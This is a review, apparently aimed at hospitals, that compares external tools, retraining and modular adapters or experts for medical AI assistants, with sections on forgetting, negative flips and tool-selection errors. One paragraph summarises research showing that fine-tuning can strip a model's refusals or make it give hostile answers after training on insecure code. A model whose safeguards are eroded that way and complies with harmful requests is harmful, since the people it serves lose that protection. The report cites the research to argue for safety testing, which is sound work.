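| The retrained model | 26.0% | 23.5% | 100% |
| BiomedParse | 52.4% | 36.4% | 66.4% |

The retrained model had half the average error of the specialist, BiomedParse, but BiomedParse was more often accurate to within 10%. It gave no usable answer in a third of cases, which are counted as failures in the third column. More than half of the measurements it did produce were within 10%, though they tended to be either close or badly wrong. The comparison also favoured the retrained model, because the researchers did not fine-tune BiomedParse on the same data.

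Another experiment in the study supports retraining over at least one kind of tool. Yao and colleagues taught their model to pass its calculations to a separate program. This eliminated the arithmetic errors, but the average error in lesion size stayed at about 26% because the model still misjudged where the lesion ended. Only better vision would have reduced that error, and retraining had already improved vision enough to matter clinically. When the researchers converted sizes into stages of kidney cancer, the retrained model's agreement with the correct stage was 0.726, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No untrained model scored above 0.361 on any of the staging or classification tasks.

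The hospital should still buy the nodule tool. On lung lesions, the retrained model drew a box that overlapped well with the correct one in only 33.4% of images. The specialist program qCT LN Quant had a median error of 11.1% when measuring the long diameter of solid nodules, although a user had already found the nodules and the two tests used different scans. Yao and colleagues suggest their model could serve as a measuring tool for an orchestrator. They did not test any of the leading closed models, such as GPT or Claude, so their results can't show how far those models have caught up.

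In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, Callaghan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether closed models could do a narrow imaging task, judging whether an MRI scan and a PET scan of the same brain lined up. The main test had 104 pairs of images, half of which the researchers had shifted or rotated. With outlines from the MRI drawn over the PET image, two small fine-tuned models scored above 98%, while GPT-6 Astra, the best general model, scored 87.5% after seeing two examples. One of the small models, ResNet-18, dates from 2016 and matched the general models with every training set except the smallest, which had 21 subjects.

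The ranking reversed when the researchers changed how they displayed the scans. With one image laid semi-transparently over the other, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.1%, while the fine-tuned MedGemma labelled every pair as aligned and so did no better than chance. A specialist tool is therefore a safe choice only while its inputs resemble its training data. A general model handles changed inputs better, but on this task it made more mistakes than the specialist when the inputs were like those the specialist was trained on.

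The study also found that newer base models did not always score higher. Given outlines and two examples, GPT-5.2 scored 63.5% in December 2025, GPT-5.4 scored 59.6% in March and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.8% in July, before GPT-6 Astra reached 87.5% in September. With so few images, the small declines may be due to chance. Even so, a hospital that upgraded in March or July would have gained nothing on this task.

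### The *Nature Medicine* comparison

The best-known comparison of general models with medical products uses written questions. In *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Both products are built on language models and look up medical sources before answering.

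The researchers used three sets of questions. They drew 500 at random from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI developed. The other 100 were questions that clinicians had asked an in-house GPT system at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. Twelve doctors graded the answers to these 100 questions without knowing which system had written them, with three doctors scoring each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The scores for the first two sets come from eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

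| Questions | General models | OpenEvidence | UpToDate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Gemini 97.4% (highest) | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| HealthBench | GPT 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0% | 62.6% | 61.3% |
| Clinicians' questions (1 to 4) | Gemini 3.62, GPT 3.54, Claude 3.52 | 3.24 | 3.17 |

Google's free AI summaries, included as a baseline, scored 3.27 on the clinicians' questions, about the same as the two medical products. All 12 doctors ranked the general models above the medical products. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented information.

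The first version of the paper had no clinicians' questions, and the journal's referees objected strongly. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have seen the questions and answers in training. OpenAI had built HealthBench, one of its models graded the answers, and another scored highest. One referee also objected to drawing conclusions about whole categories of system from two products and three general models. The researchers then added the private questions and grading by doctors, replaced the single AI grader with a panel of AI graders from three companies, and dropped the analysis by category. They now treat the doctors' grades as their main evidence.

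Those grades have weaknesses too. Doctors who scored the same answer agreed only modestly on the exact mark, though they were within one point of each other about nine times in ten. The questions came from clinicians who were already using a GPT system, and may suit such systems better than the average clinical question. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity (2.84), which the researchers interpret as poor communication rather than a lack of knowledge. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the method would favour the more fluent and conversational general models. Ghassemi also found the result unsurprising, because general models often overtake smaller bespoke ones once they are large enough to take in specialist data.

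The study is less useful for choosing between tools and retraining than its title suggests, and it is poor evidence that a single model beats a modular system. The researchers retrained nothing, and they turned on web search for the general models, so both the general and the medical systems could look things up. They compared five finished systems, two of which had undisclosed designs, and cannot explain why the medical ones did worse. The results are still good evidence that a medical label does not guarantee better answers.

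The ranking may not last either. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest, but the researchers stand by their work and disclosures. According to Spichak, a later study found OpenEvidence ahead of the general models, but the company helped develop and run the data collection and paid the doctors who graded the answers. In September 2026, TechTarget reported the company's own figures for a new model, which answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, so the scores on that test are now too close to separate the leading systems.

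### What retraining costs

Few organisations can afford to train a large base model from scratch. Many more can afford to fine-tune one, but this still costs more than training a small tool. In Jiang and colleagues' search experiments, training the central model took about 33 times as long as training a separate search model.

Expert labels are often harder to get than computing power. Yao and colleagues assembled 24.3 million annotations from 22 public datasets, but almost all mark only where an organ or lesion is. About 32,000 give the size of a lesion and fewer than 8,000 give an angle or a distance. Even these exist only because specialists had already outlined structures or marked points by hand. A model for a whole hospital would need similar work from pathologists, cardiologists, dermatologists and others. Yao and colleagues also describe combining their measuring tasks with ordinary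 diagnosis and description in one model as an open problem. Specialising a model can also weaken its existing abilities. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* records a decline on general, non-medical tests and calls it a worthwhile trade for better medical imaging.

Testing may be the largest recurring cost, because retraining can affect every task the model performs. The *Nature Medicine* study needed 300 ratings from doctors to assess one system on 100 questions. At that rate, a hospital that used its model for 20 jobs would need 6,000 ratings after each retraining. Stored cases with known answers would reduce the work, but somebody would still have to read free-text reports, and using AI graders would bring back the problem that the referees complained about. Even narrow products rarely get the strongest kind of test, a randomised controlled trial. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler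 and Buettner, 2026) cites an analysis in which only 22 of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices had been through one.

A hospital that uses a general model as supplied does not pay for training, but it still has to test the model, and it has to test more often when models improve faster. The GPT models that Callaghan and colleagues compared came out on four dates within about nine months, so a hospital that wanted each improvement would have had to repeat its tests three times. A supplier with its own fine-tuned version would also have had to repeat the fine-tuning, because the adjusted weights were made for the old base model.

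## The case for separable parts inside the model

The third approach falls between adding tools and retraining the whole model. It trains each new ability as a separate block of weights inside one model. A hospital could update the nodule block in its assistant's model without retraining the block that handles guideline searches. Researchers usually build these blocks as adapters or "experts", and some merge separately trained models into one.

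### Adapters

The commonest kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a neural network holds its weights in a matrix, *W*, and multiplies its input by it. To train an adapter, developers freeze *W* and add the product of two much thinner matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If the layer takes in *m* numbers and puts out *n*, then *W* has *n* × *m* weights, *B* has *n* × *r* and *A* has *r* × *m*. The rank, *r*, is a small number that the developer chooses. *A* compresses the input to *r* numbers, and *B* expands them into a correction to the layer's usual output. If *m* and *n* are both 4,096, *W* has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, *A* and *B* have 65,536 each, so the adapter adds 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many as *W*. For a whole model, *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports 17.4 million adapter weights, which take up 35 megabytes, against 1.7 billion weights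 in the base model.

Because *W* never changes, switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly, and one base model can serve many adapters. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers, suggests 100 to 1,000 training examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. It also advises trying better prompts or tool calls first, because adapters are demanding to train and need retraining when the operating system changes.

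### Mixtures of experts and merging

Each layer of a typical language model contains an attention block, which relates the words of a text to each other, and a feed-forward network, which processes them one at a time. A mixture of experts replaces that single network with several, called experts, and adds a router, a small set of weights that scores the experts for each word or part of a word. The output is

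*y* = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> *M*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)

where *x* is the input, *M*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is what expert *i* makes of it, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share the router gives that expert. The sum covers only the few experts with the highest scores. Developers normally train the experts and the router together, to get a large model that is cheap to run, so an expert need not correspond to any ability a person would recognise.

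In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained the experts separately. The method is meant for organisations such as hospitals and banks, which hold useful data but can't share it. Each organisation takes a copy of the same public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert beside it on its own data. The experts can then work together because each has learned to work with the same frozen model. To remove an expert, a developer deletes its network and its row in the router. Across 31 tasks, the combined model scored on average 41% higher, in relative terms, than the public model. Training experts separately is another answer to the problem Ferber and colleagues raised, that no single organisation has all the data for medicine. However, the seven "private" datasets were stand-ins such as news, computer code and Reddit posts, and none came from a hospital.

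Merging is a simpler method, in which developers fine-tune several copies of one model and average the weights. It needs no router and makes the model no larger, but nobody can easily remove a part afterwards. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) points out that adding another adapter to a merged model means rebuilding the merge, which alters the old skills again.

### Four experts trained separately

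Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the *FlexOlmo* approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and work through problems. They began with a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model and added experts for mathematics, programming, tool use and safety. The safety expert was meant to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

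1. The researchers trained each expert beside a frozen copy of the original feed-forward networks. The mathematics and programming experts first trained on a large body of text in their subject, then on worked examples, then by practice on problems whose answers a program could check. The other two had only the worked examples.
2. In the later stages, the researchers also let the layers that all experts share change. With the shared input and output layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored only 20.3 on tool use, compared with 46.4 when they could change.
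3. They put the experts side by side in one model and averaged the different versions of the shared layers.
4. They trained the router alone, on 5% of the worked examples.

The overall score in the table is the average of seven categories, four of which are shown.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Programming | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
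| Plain merging, after training on subject texts | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| Plain merging, without that stage | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 78.5 | 42.6 |
| Continued training of the original model | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 93.1 | 38.8 |
| Separate experts | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Full retraining | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 | 43.2 |

The separate experts beat continued training by 3.8 points and came within 1.4 points of full retraining, which requires access to the original training pipeline. Plain merging almost destroyed the model's performance when the copies had trained on subject texts, probably because their weights had moved too far apart to average. The comparison with retraining somewhat favors the experts, because their joint model has five feed-forward networks in each layer and the retrained model has one. The joint model's score fell to 38.8 when only two of the five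 could run at a time.

Morrison and colleagues report that adding experts does not degrade existing abilities, which holds for the experts they had already added but not for the original model's chat ability. Its chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.5 after the first two experts were added and did not recover. Continued training lowered the score about as much, and full retraining lowered it less.

The results for upgrades are more encouraging. When the researchers replaced an older programming expert with one trained on newer data, the programming score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. A better mathematics expert raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2. No other category fell by more than 0.5 points in either case. This is good evidence that developers can replace one expert without retraining the others. They still have to retrain the router, and the shared layers change because they are an average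 that includes the new expert's version. A hospital would therefore still have to retest its older tasks, but it could reasonably expect small changes.

### Loading adapters like tools

In *WeAct*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) keep the parts separate even while the system runs. They trained three adapters for Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, with one to plan a research task, one to search the web and one to write up the answer. The model loads an adapter with a tool call, much as it would call a calculator. The adapter's weights then affect everything the model produces until another call unloads them. All three adapters work in the same conversation, so the search results are still there as text when the writing adapter is loaded.

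With the adapters in a fixed order, the system averaged 45.5% on eight sets of research questions, compared with 42.8% for the same model after full fine-tuning. When the model selected the adapters itself, it averaged 43.2%, too small a lead over full fine-tuning to mean much. Merging the three adapters gave 35.7% at best, less than the 38.7% from one large adapter trained on everything.

The researchers then added an adapter for calculating with code to the finished system and trained its writing adapter further on new material. The writing scores below are for the fixed order.

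| Change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code adapter added | MegaScience, 200 questions | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| | SciBench, 575 questions | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| | DS-1000, 100 questions | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Writing adapter refreshed | ResearchQA | 58.3 | 60.7 |
| | DeepResearchBench | 26.5 | 27.7 |

The code adapter's gains were five, three and two extra correct answers, so they could be due to chance. On GAIA, a general test that the researchers used to check for damage, the score rose by one point, or about one question. The adapter therefore did no visible harm, but the experiment is weak evidence that it helped. The gains from the writing refresh are also modest, although they appeared on both tests and under both ways of choosing adapters.

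The refreshed adapter became slightly worse at its old work. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, fell from 3.56 to 2.76 on the new writing material but rose from 1.59 to 1.66 on the old. Separate adapters protect searching when writing is updated, but they don't protect old writing skills from new ones. Although the base model was frozen, its score on a test of following instructions fell by about 3.5 points from 77.8 with the adapters available, compared with a fall of 15 points after full fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues add that they don't know how many adapters a model can reliably choose between, and that a new one may change which adapter the model picks; suppliers of external tools have the same problem.

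### Modules written by an AI agent

*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, November 2026) describes a way to add modules to a model without ordinary training. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, wrote new weights directly into two small language models, much as a programmer adds code to a program. Each module consists of extra attention heads and neurons inside the existing layers. A gate keeps their output at zero unless the prompt has the form of the module's task.

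With five such modules, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 41.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, up from 20.0. Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.0. The modules did not change any of the model's predictions on a million words and word-parts of unrelated text. The agent also wrote a module that multiplied 20-digit numbers correctly, although it could run the model only on numbers of up to six digits. An adapter trained on a comparable amount of practice material got about 1% of the longer problems right.

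Five of the 50 sessions in this part of the work reached a 12-hour limit without producing a module. Of the 45 finished modules, four had small side effects, and one cut the score for following instructions by 2.2 points. In the second model, Gemma-3-1B, combining any multiplication module with the object-tracking modules either caused multiplication errors or changed the tracking answers, so Rivadeneira Quintero left multiplication out of the combined model. The modules also depend on the wording of the task. The combined Gemma model solved every navigation puzzle in the standard wording but only 78.3% of reworded ones. On a laptop's graphics chip, three of the five Qwen multiplication modules had no effect on a sample problem.

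All these tasks have exact procedures that the agent could work out and write down. Nobody has such a procedure for telling a nodule from a blood vessel, so the method is unlikely to replace training on scans soon.

### What separable parts give up

Parts that work well alone may still fail in combination. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on who was married to whom and another on where the spouses lived. They combined the two, by averaging or by routing, and asked where a given person's spouse lived. Fewer than 10% of the answers were correct, whatever the size of the model. Their mathematical analysis of a simplified model suggests that each adapter changes the output for one kind of question, and that a question needing both facts partly triggers both adapters. The model then blends two answers instead of first identifying the spouse and then finding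 where that person lives. Performance improved when the researchers added a third adapter trained on the combined question.

A nodule adapter and a guideline adapter could fail in the same way when a doctor asks whether a nodule needs a follow-up scan. External tools make this less likely because the measurement appears in the conversation before the guideline search begins. *WeAct* shares this advantage because it runs one adapter at a time and keeps the results as text.

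The parts also depend on the base model. Morrison and colleagues would have to retrain all their experts to move to a new base model. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) notes that when a supplier replaces or withdraws a base model, developers normally have to retrain or discard their adapters. In the *Heirloom* experiments, Chen and colleagues copied personal adapters for tagging films onto an updated model with the same design. The adapters still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and the new combination failed on 23% of the cases that the old one had got right. The next generation of the model had fewer layers and a different vocabulary, so the adapters could not load.

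Retraining can take a lot of computing time for a company with many adapters. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that retraining 2,000 adapters at four hours each would take 8,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A supplier can also stop supporting adapters. Apple required app developers to train a separate adapter for each version of its toolkit. It later told a developer in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on its developer forum, that it no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems.

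Two methods partly remedy this. *ReLoRA* starts the new adapter from a mixture of the old one and the changes to the base model, and reaches the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the methods it was compared with. *Heirloom* has the old model and its adapter answer stored questions, then trains a new adapter to give the same answers. On film tagging, this came within 1.7 points of retraining with the user's own labels. A hospital could use the same method to avoid labelling its scans again, although the new adapter might repeat the old one's mistakes. With either method, the hospital has to test the new adapter.

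A part inside the weights is also harder to inspect than a tool. Fujifilm's nodule program returns an outline and a volume that a radiologist can check against the scan, whereas an adapter returns only corrections to the numbers inside each layer, which a doctor cannot interpret. *WeAct* does record which adapter was active at each step, so an engineer could trace a mistake to a stage of the work, but not to a wrong measurement.

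Selling or licensing a part separately is harder for similar reasons. Fujifilm can sell one program to hospitals with different language models. A company selling a nodule adapter would have to train and test a separate version for each base model, which would require access to the model's weights or its supplier's cooperation. The test results for each version would apply only to that adapter and base model together. *FlexOlmo* does give the owners of training data more control than ordinary retraining would. If a hospital's permission to use its patients' data expired, developers could remove the expert trained on that data without retraining the rest of the model.

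## Whether one part can change without disturbing the rest

After a hospital updates a nodule tool, swaps an adapter or fine-tunes its assistant, the earlier test results for the parts it did not change remain valid only if the conditions of those tests still hold.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Software engineers often describe a component by its assumptions and its guarantee. The assumptions are the conditions that the rest of the system must meet, and the guarantee is what the component then delivers:

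if *x* ∈ *A*, then *f*(*x*) meets *G*

Here *x* is the input, *A* is the range of inputs tested, *f* is the component and *G* is its tested performance. For an AI component, *G* is usually a statistic, such as a median volume error of 20.7%. If an input falls outside *A*, the component may still work, but the tests provide no evidence that it will.

The mix of inputs matters as well as the range. Suppose a tool measures 95% of large nodules correctly and 70% of small ones. Its overall accuracy is 90% if a fifth of the nodules are small, and 80% if three-fifths are. A new orchestrator that calls the tool mainly for small nodules would therefore lower the tool's overall accuracy without changing the tool's code.

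Here, one part is independent of another if it still receives the inputs it was tested on after a developer replaces the other. Each external tool has its own code and weights, so a developer can replace another part without altering it. But the orchestrator chooses the tools' inputs, and when Ferber and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Llama, the tools began to receive requests with missing fields. Retraining a single model, by contrast, can affect any of its abilities, so the developer has to measure them all.

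### What a model forgets

A neural network trained on something new may lose abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Unless developers mix in old examples or restrict changes to the weights, the new training doesn't penalize errors on the old tasks and can change the weights those tasks relied on.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models forget during post-training. They tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks, and compared the answers question by question because learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far below what earlier experiments on continual learning had suggested, and larger models forgot less. But models specialised in mathematics forgot noticeably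 more than others, and when models were trained to follow instructions, their largest losses were in general knowledge and culture.

Some of the loss may occur because the model has become worse at following instructions, even though it still has the knowledge. For example, a model specialised in programming might answer a question about a US president and then add computer code. Better prompts can recover some of the loss, so they are worth trying before a hospital gives up on a fine-tuned model. None of the training in the study was medical, so the results are only a rough guide to the effects of teaching a model to measure nodules.

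Safety behaviour needs separate tests, because benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning don't show whether a model still refuses harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then gave hostile or dangerous answers to some questions unrelated to code. These models are old and the data were not medical, but a hospital has no good reason to assume that its own fine-tuned model is exempt. The loss is avoidable, since further training that included safety examples raised the safety score in experiments by Morrison and colleagues.

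### Cases that turn from right to wrong

A rise in average accuracy can hide new mistakes. Suppose a hospital tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 60 of the old version's mistakes and makes 40 new ones, called negative flips. These are half of the new version's mistakes, and doctors who have learned where the old version goes wrong will not be looking for them.

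*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, here 4%. Another 6% of cases improved, so accuracy rose by 2 percentage points. Some researchers divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 40 out of 900, or 4.4%, so a hospital should check which figure a supplier is quoting.

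Flips occur even when accuracy has not improved. Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same data, with different random starting weights. Both versions scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were for the worse, replacing one version with the other would cause a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no gain in accuracy.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counted flips in real updates to small language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

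| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | GSM8K | +12.7 | 132 of 559 (23.6%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MMLU-Pro | +8.2 | 274 of 999 (27.4%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |

The multiple-choice figures look worse than they are, because a model that guesses will sometimes be right before an update and wrong after it. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that flip through luck alone as

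*F*<sub>chance</sub> = (1 − *a*<sub>old</sub>) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*<sub>new</sub>)

where *a* is accuracy and *k* is the number of options. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options. When Qwen2 became Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 33.3% to 41.5%, so the formula gives about 4.3% of all questions. The actual figure was 9.1%, so luck could explain nearly half of the flips. Flips should also be rarer in the best current models, since the negative flip rate can't exceed the new version's error rate.

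Suppliers can reduce flips, but they have to do it during training. Yan and colleagues penalised a new classifier for departing from the old one's outputs, with an extra penalty on images the old one had classified correctly. The negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. A related method protects old categories when a classifier learns new ones, but *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that the classifier may then learn the new categories less well.

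A hospital that can still run the old version could send it the riskiest cases. Sheng and Lu tried this on three updates, sending 10% of cases to the old model. The best warning signal for each update caught between 29% and 40% of the flips, but overall accuracy clearly improved in only one of the three. The old model also got some cases wrong that the new one would have got right, and no single signal worked best for every update. The signals also require access to a model's internal numbers, which suppliers of closed models do not provide.

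### "Changing anything changes everything"

Replacing a tool can cause negative flips, just as retraining a model can, and their effects can spread. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google called this problem "changing anything changes everything". They were describing models that combine many input signals, where if one signal changes, retraining alters the weight given to all the others. They also pointed out that improving one component can make the whole system worse if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the other components.

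The slogan is too strong for a modular system whose orchestrator stays fixed, because updating the nodule tool does not change the orchestrator's weights. But people adjust to a tool's errors. Suppose the old nodule tool overestimated volumes by 10%, and the hospital raised its threshold for a follow-up scan to compensate. If the supplier corrects the error, the assistant will start to miss nodules that need follow-up, even though the supplier's own tests would show only an improvement.

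*Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI agents for examining tissue slides, found that experiments that change one component and hold the others constant are uncommon. The systems reviewed differ in their language models, training data and computing budgets, so it is hard to tell which part produced a gain.

### Choosing from a longer list of tools

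Adding a tool can go smoothly. In *MedAI*, Cofala, Schrader and colleagues (2025) connected TxAgent to DailyMed, a database of full drug labels, by registering a short description of the new tool. TxAgent found and used the tool through its existing selection process, and accuracy rose without retraining. However, the team reports only overall accuracy, so some answers that were previously right may have become wrong.

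The difficulty grows with the list. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini lists of 5 to 200 "skills", which are sets of instructions that a model selects by their descriptions, much as it selects tools. Accuracy stayed above 90% with up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% with 200. The results fit a simple curve:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (*N*/κ)<sup>γ</sup>)

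*N* is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a short list, and κ is the list length at which accuracy has halved, about 84 skills for GPT-4o. The exponent γ was above 1.5 for both models, so accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply.

Similar descriptions caused much of the loss in accuracy. With 20 clearly different skills, both models always chose correctly. When Li made half of the 20 closely resemble the others, such as a skill for averages alongside one for sums, accuracy fell by 18% to 30%. In a hospital system that already has a nodule tool, adding a tool that measures lymph nodes may therefore cause more selection errors than adding ten tools for booking appointments.

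GPT-4o is an old model, and Li's skills were artificial. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?*, ran a test closer to medical practice and later extended it to newer models. They simulated radiology tools that always worked, then added tools irrelevant to the task. With 12 to 15 tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right tools for the task 81.5% of the time and carried out 85.6% of its plans in full. With 169 tools, those figures fell to 61.7% and 42.5%. The useful tools were the same throughout, so testing any one of them alone would not have revealed the decline.

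Other studies outside medicine found losses that varied in size. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) tested a small Qwen model, and *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compared ways of presenting tools to a Qwen agent on ten tasks.

| Study | Number of tools or skills | Result with the short list | Result with the long list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, GPT-4o models | 20, then 200 | Above 90% correct choices | About 20% |
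| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–15, then 169 | 81.5% correct tools | 61.7% |
| *Self-Evolving Agents*, Qwen2.5-7B | 15, then 120 | 67.7% accuracy | 50.8% |
| *Beyond Plain MCP*, all tools in the prompt | 42, then 2,000 | 9 of 10 tasks completed | None, because the descriptions did not fit |

A model given too many tools may also fail to use any. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the share of requests in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the list of tools grew. A doctor may not notice this failure, because the assistant still writes a fluent answer.

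Developers can avoid much of the loss by showing the model fewer tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that letting Claude Opus 4.5 search a large library and load only the tools it needed raised its accuracy from 79.5% to 88.1% in internal tests. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) varied the number of tools shown with each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then picked the right tool 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% with a fixed list of five.

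However, the search is one more component to test. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, a step that preselected likely tools included the right one only 65% of the time with 200 tools, and 44% with 2,000. The agent did better when it could write code to reach the full library, completing nine of the ten tasks even with 2,000 tools. Good engineering can therefore largely solve the problem of long tool lists, but each solution changes the orchestrator's side of the system, and the hospital has to test it with its own tools.

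### COTEX: three tools added in sequence

In *Continual Tool-Space Extension Learning for Multimodal Agents*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) added three tools, one at a time, to DeepEyesV2, an agent that works with images and text. The agent could already crop images, run code and search the web. The researchers added a text reader, then an object detector, then a program that estimates which objects are nearer to the camera. Each new tool was an already trained model whose weights stayed frozen.

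Their method, COTEX, trains a small adapter for each tool in a way meant to protect the others.

1. The agent attempts problems that already have known answers, using the new tool. The researchers keep the attempts that end in the right answer as training examples.
2. They compare the agent's weights with those of the model it was built from, and find the directions of change that most affect whether it calls a tool at all.
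3. Among those directions, they identify the ones that most affect which existing tool it picks.
4. They train the new adapter only along the directions from step 2 that are at right angles to those from step 3. The agent can then reuse what it has learned about when to call a tool, with little effect on its existing choices.

After adding all three tools, the researchers had the agent practise, rewarding it for correct answers and sparing tool use. The second column below gives scores on a test of fine visual detail that relies on the agent's original cropping tool. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

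| Stage | Fine detail | Reading text | Detecting objects | Judging depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 81.7 | – | – | – |
| Text reader added | 81.7 | 46.4 | – | – |
| Detector added | 83.8 | 45.8 | 50.6 | – |
| Depth tool added | 80.6 | 42.2 | 35.6 | 93.5 |
| After practice | 83.3 | 44.0 | 47.1 | 74.0 |

COTEX protected the original cropping ability well, but adding the depth tool cut detection from 50.6% to 35.6%, even though the detector's weights had not changed. At that stage the agent called the detector in only 32.2% of the detection cases. After practice it called the detector in 82.8% of them, which recovered most of the loss. The same practice reduced depth accuracy from 93.5% to 74.0%, although the agent called the depth tool every time. The agent must therefore have become worse at making the requests or at using the results.

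The samples for the new tools were small. Detection fell by 13 of 87 cases and depth by 15 of 77, and the agent had practised on these same examples. On BLINK, an outside test of depth, the finished agent scored 87.1%, compared with 41.1% for the original, so the additions were worth having. Other methods had different trade-offs. KeepLoRA, for example, slightly improved detection when the depth tool was added, but its fine-detail score had fallen to 74.3% by the end.

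Seo and colleagues also added the tools without any training, by putting descriptions and worked examples in the prompt. This is closest to what a hospital does when it connects a tool. Adding the tools this way raised the BLINK score from 41.1% to 62.1%, but even though the weights had not changed, the score on MC-Bench, a test of locating objects across several images, fell from 38.4% to 27.1%.

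### Errors passed along a chain

A system made of good parts can still be mediocre. Suppose the assistant sends the right request to the nodule tool 87.5% of the time, which is the rate at which GPT-4 completed the necessary tool calls in the oncology study. Suppose also that the tool measures 95% of nodules acceptably, and that the assistant reports 95% of the measurements correctly. If the errors are independent,

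0.875 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.79

so about one case in five goes wrong, although no single step fails more than one time in eight.

The errors in a real chain are seldom independent. A blurred scan with unusual anatomy may confuse both the assistant and the tool. In general, the chance that all three steps succeed is

*P*(1) × *P*(2 given 1) × *P*(3 given 1 and 2)

and separate tests of each part do not supply the later terms. With the same success rates of 87.5%, 95% and 95%, the whole chain could work in anything from 77.5% of cases, if no two failures ever fell on the same case, to 87.5%, if they overlapped as much as possible.

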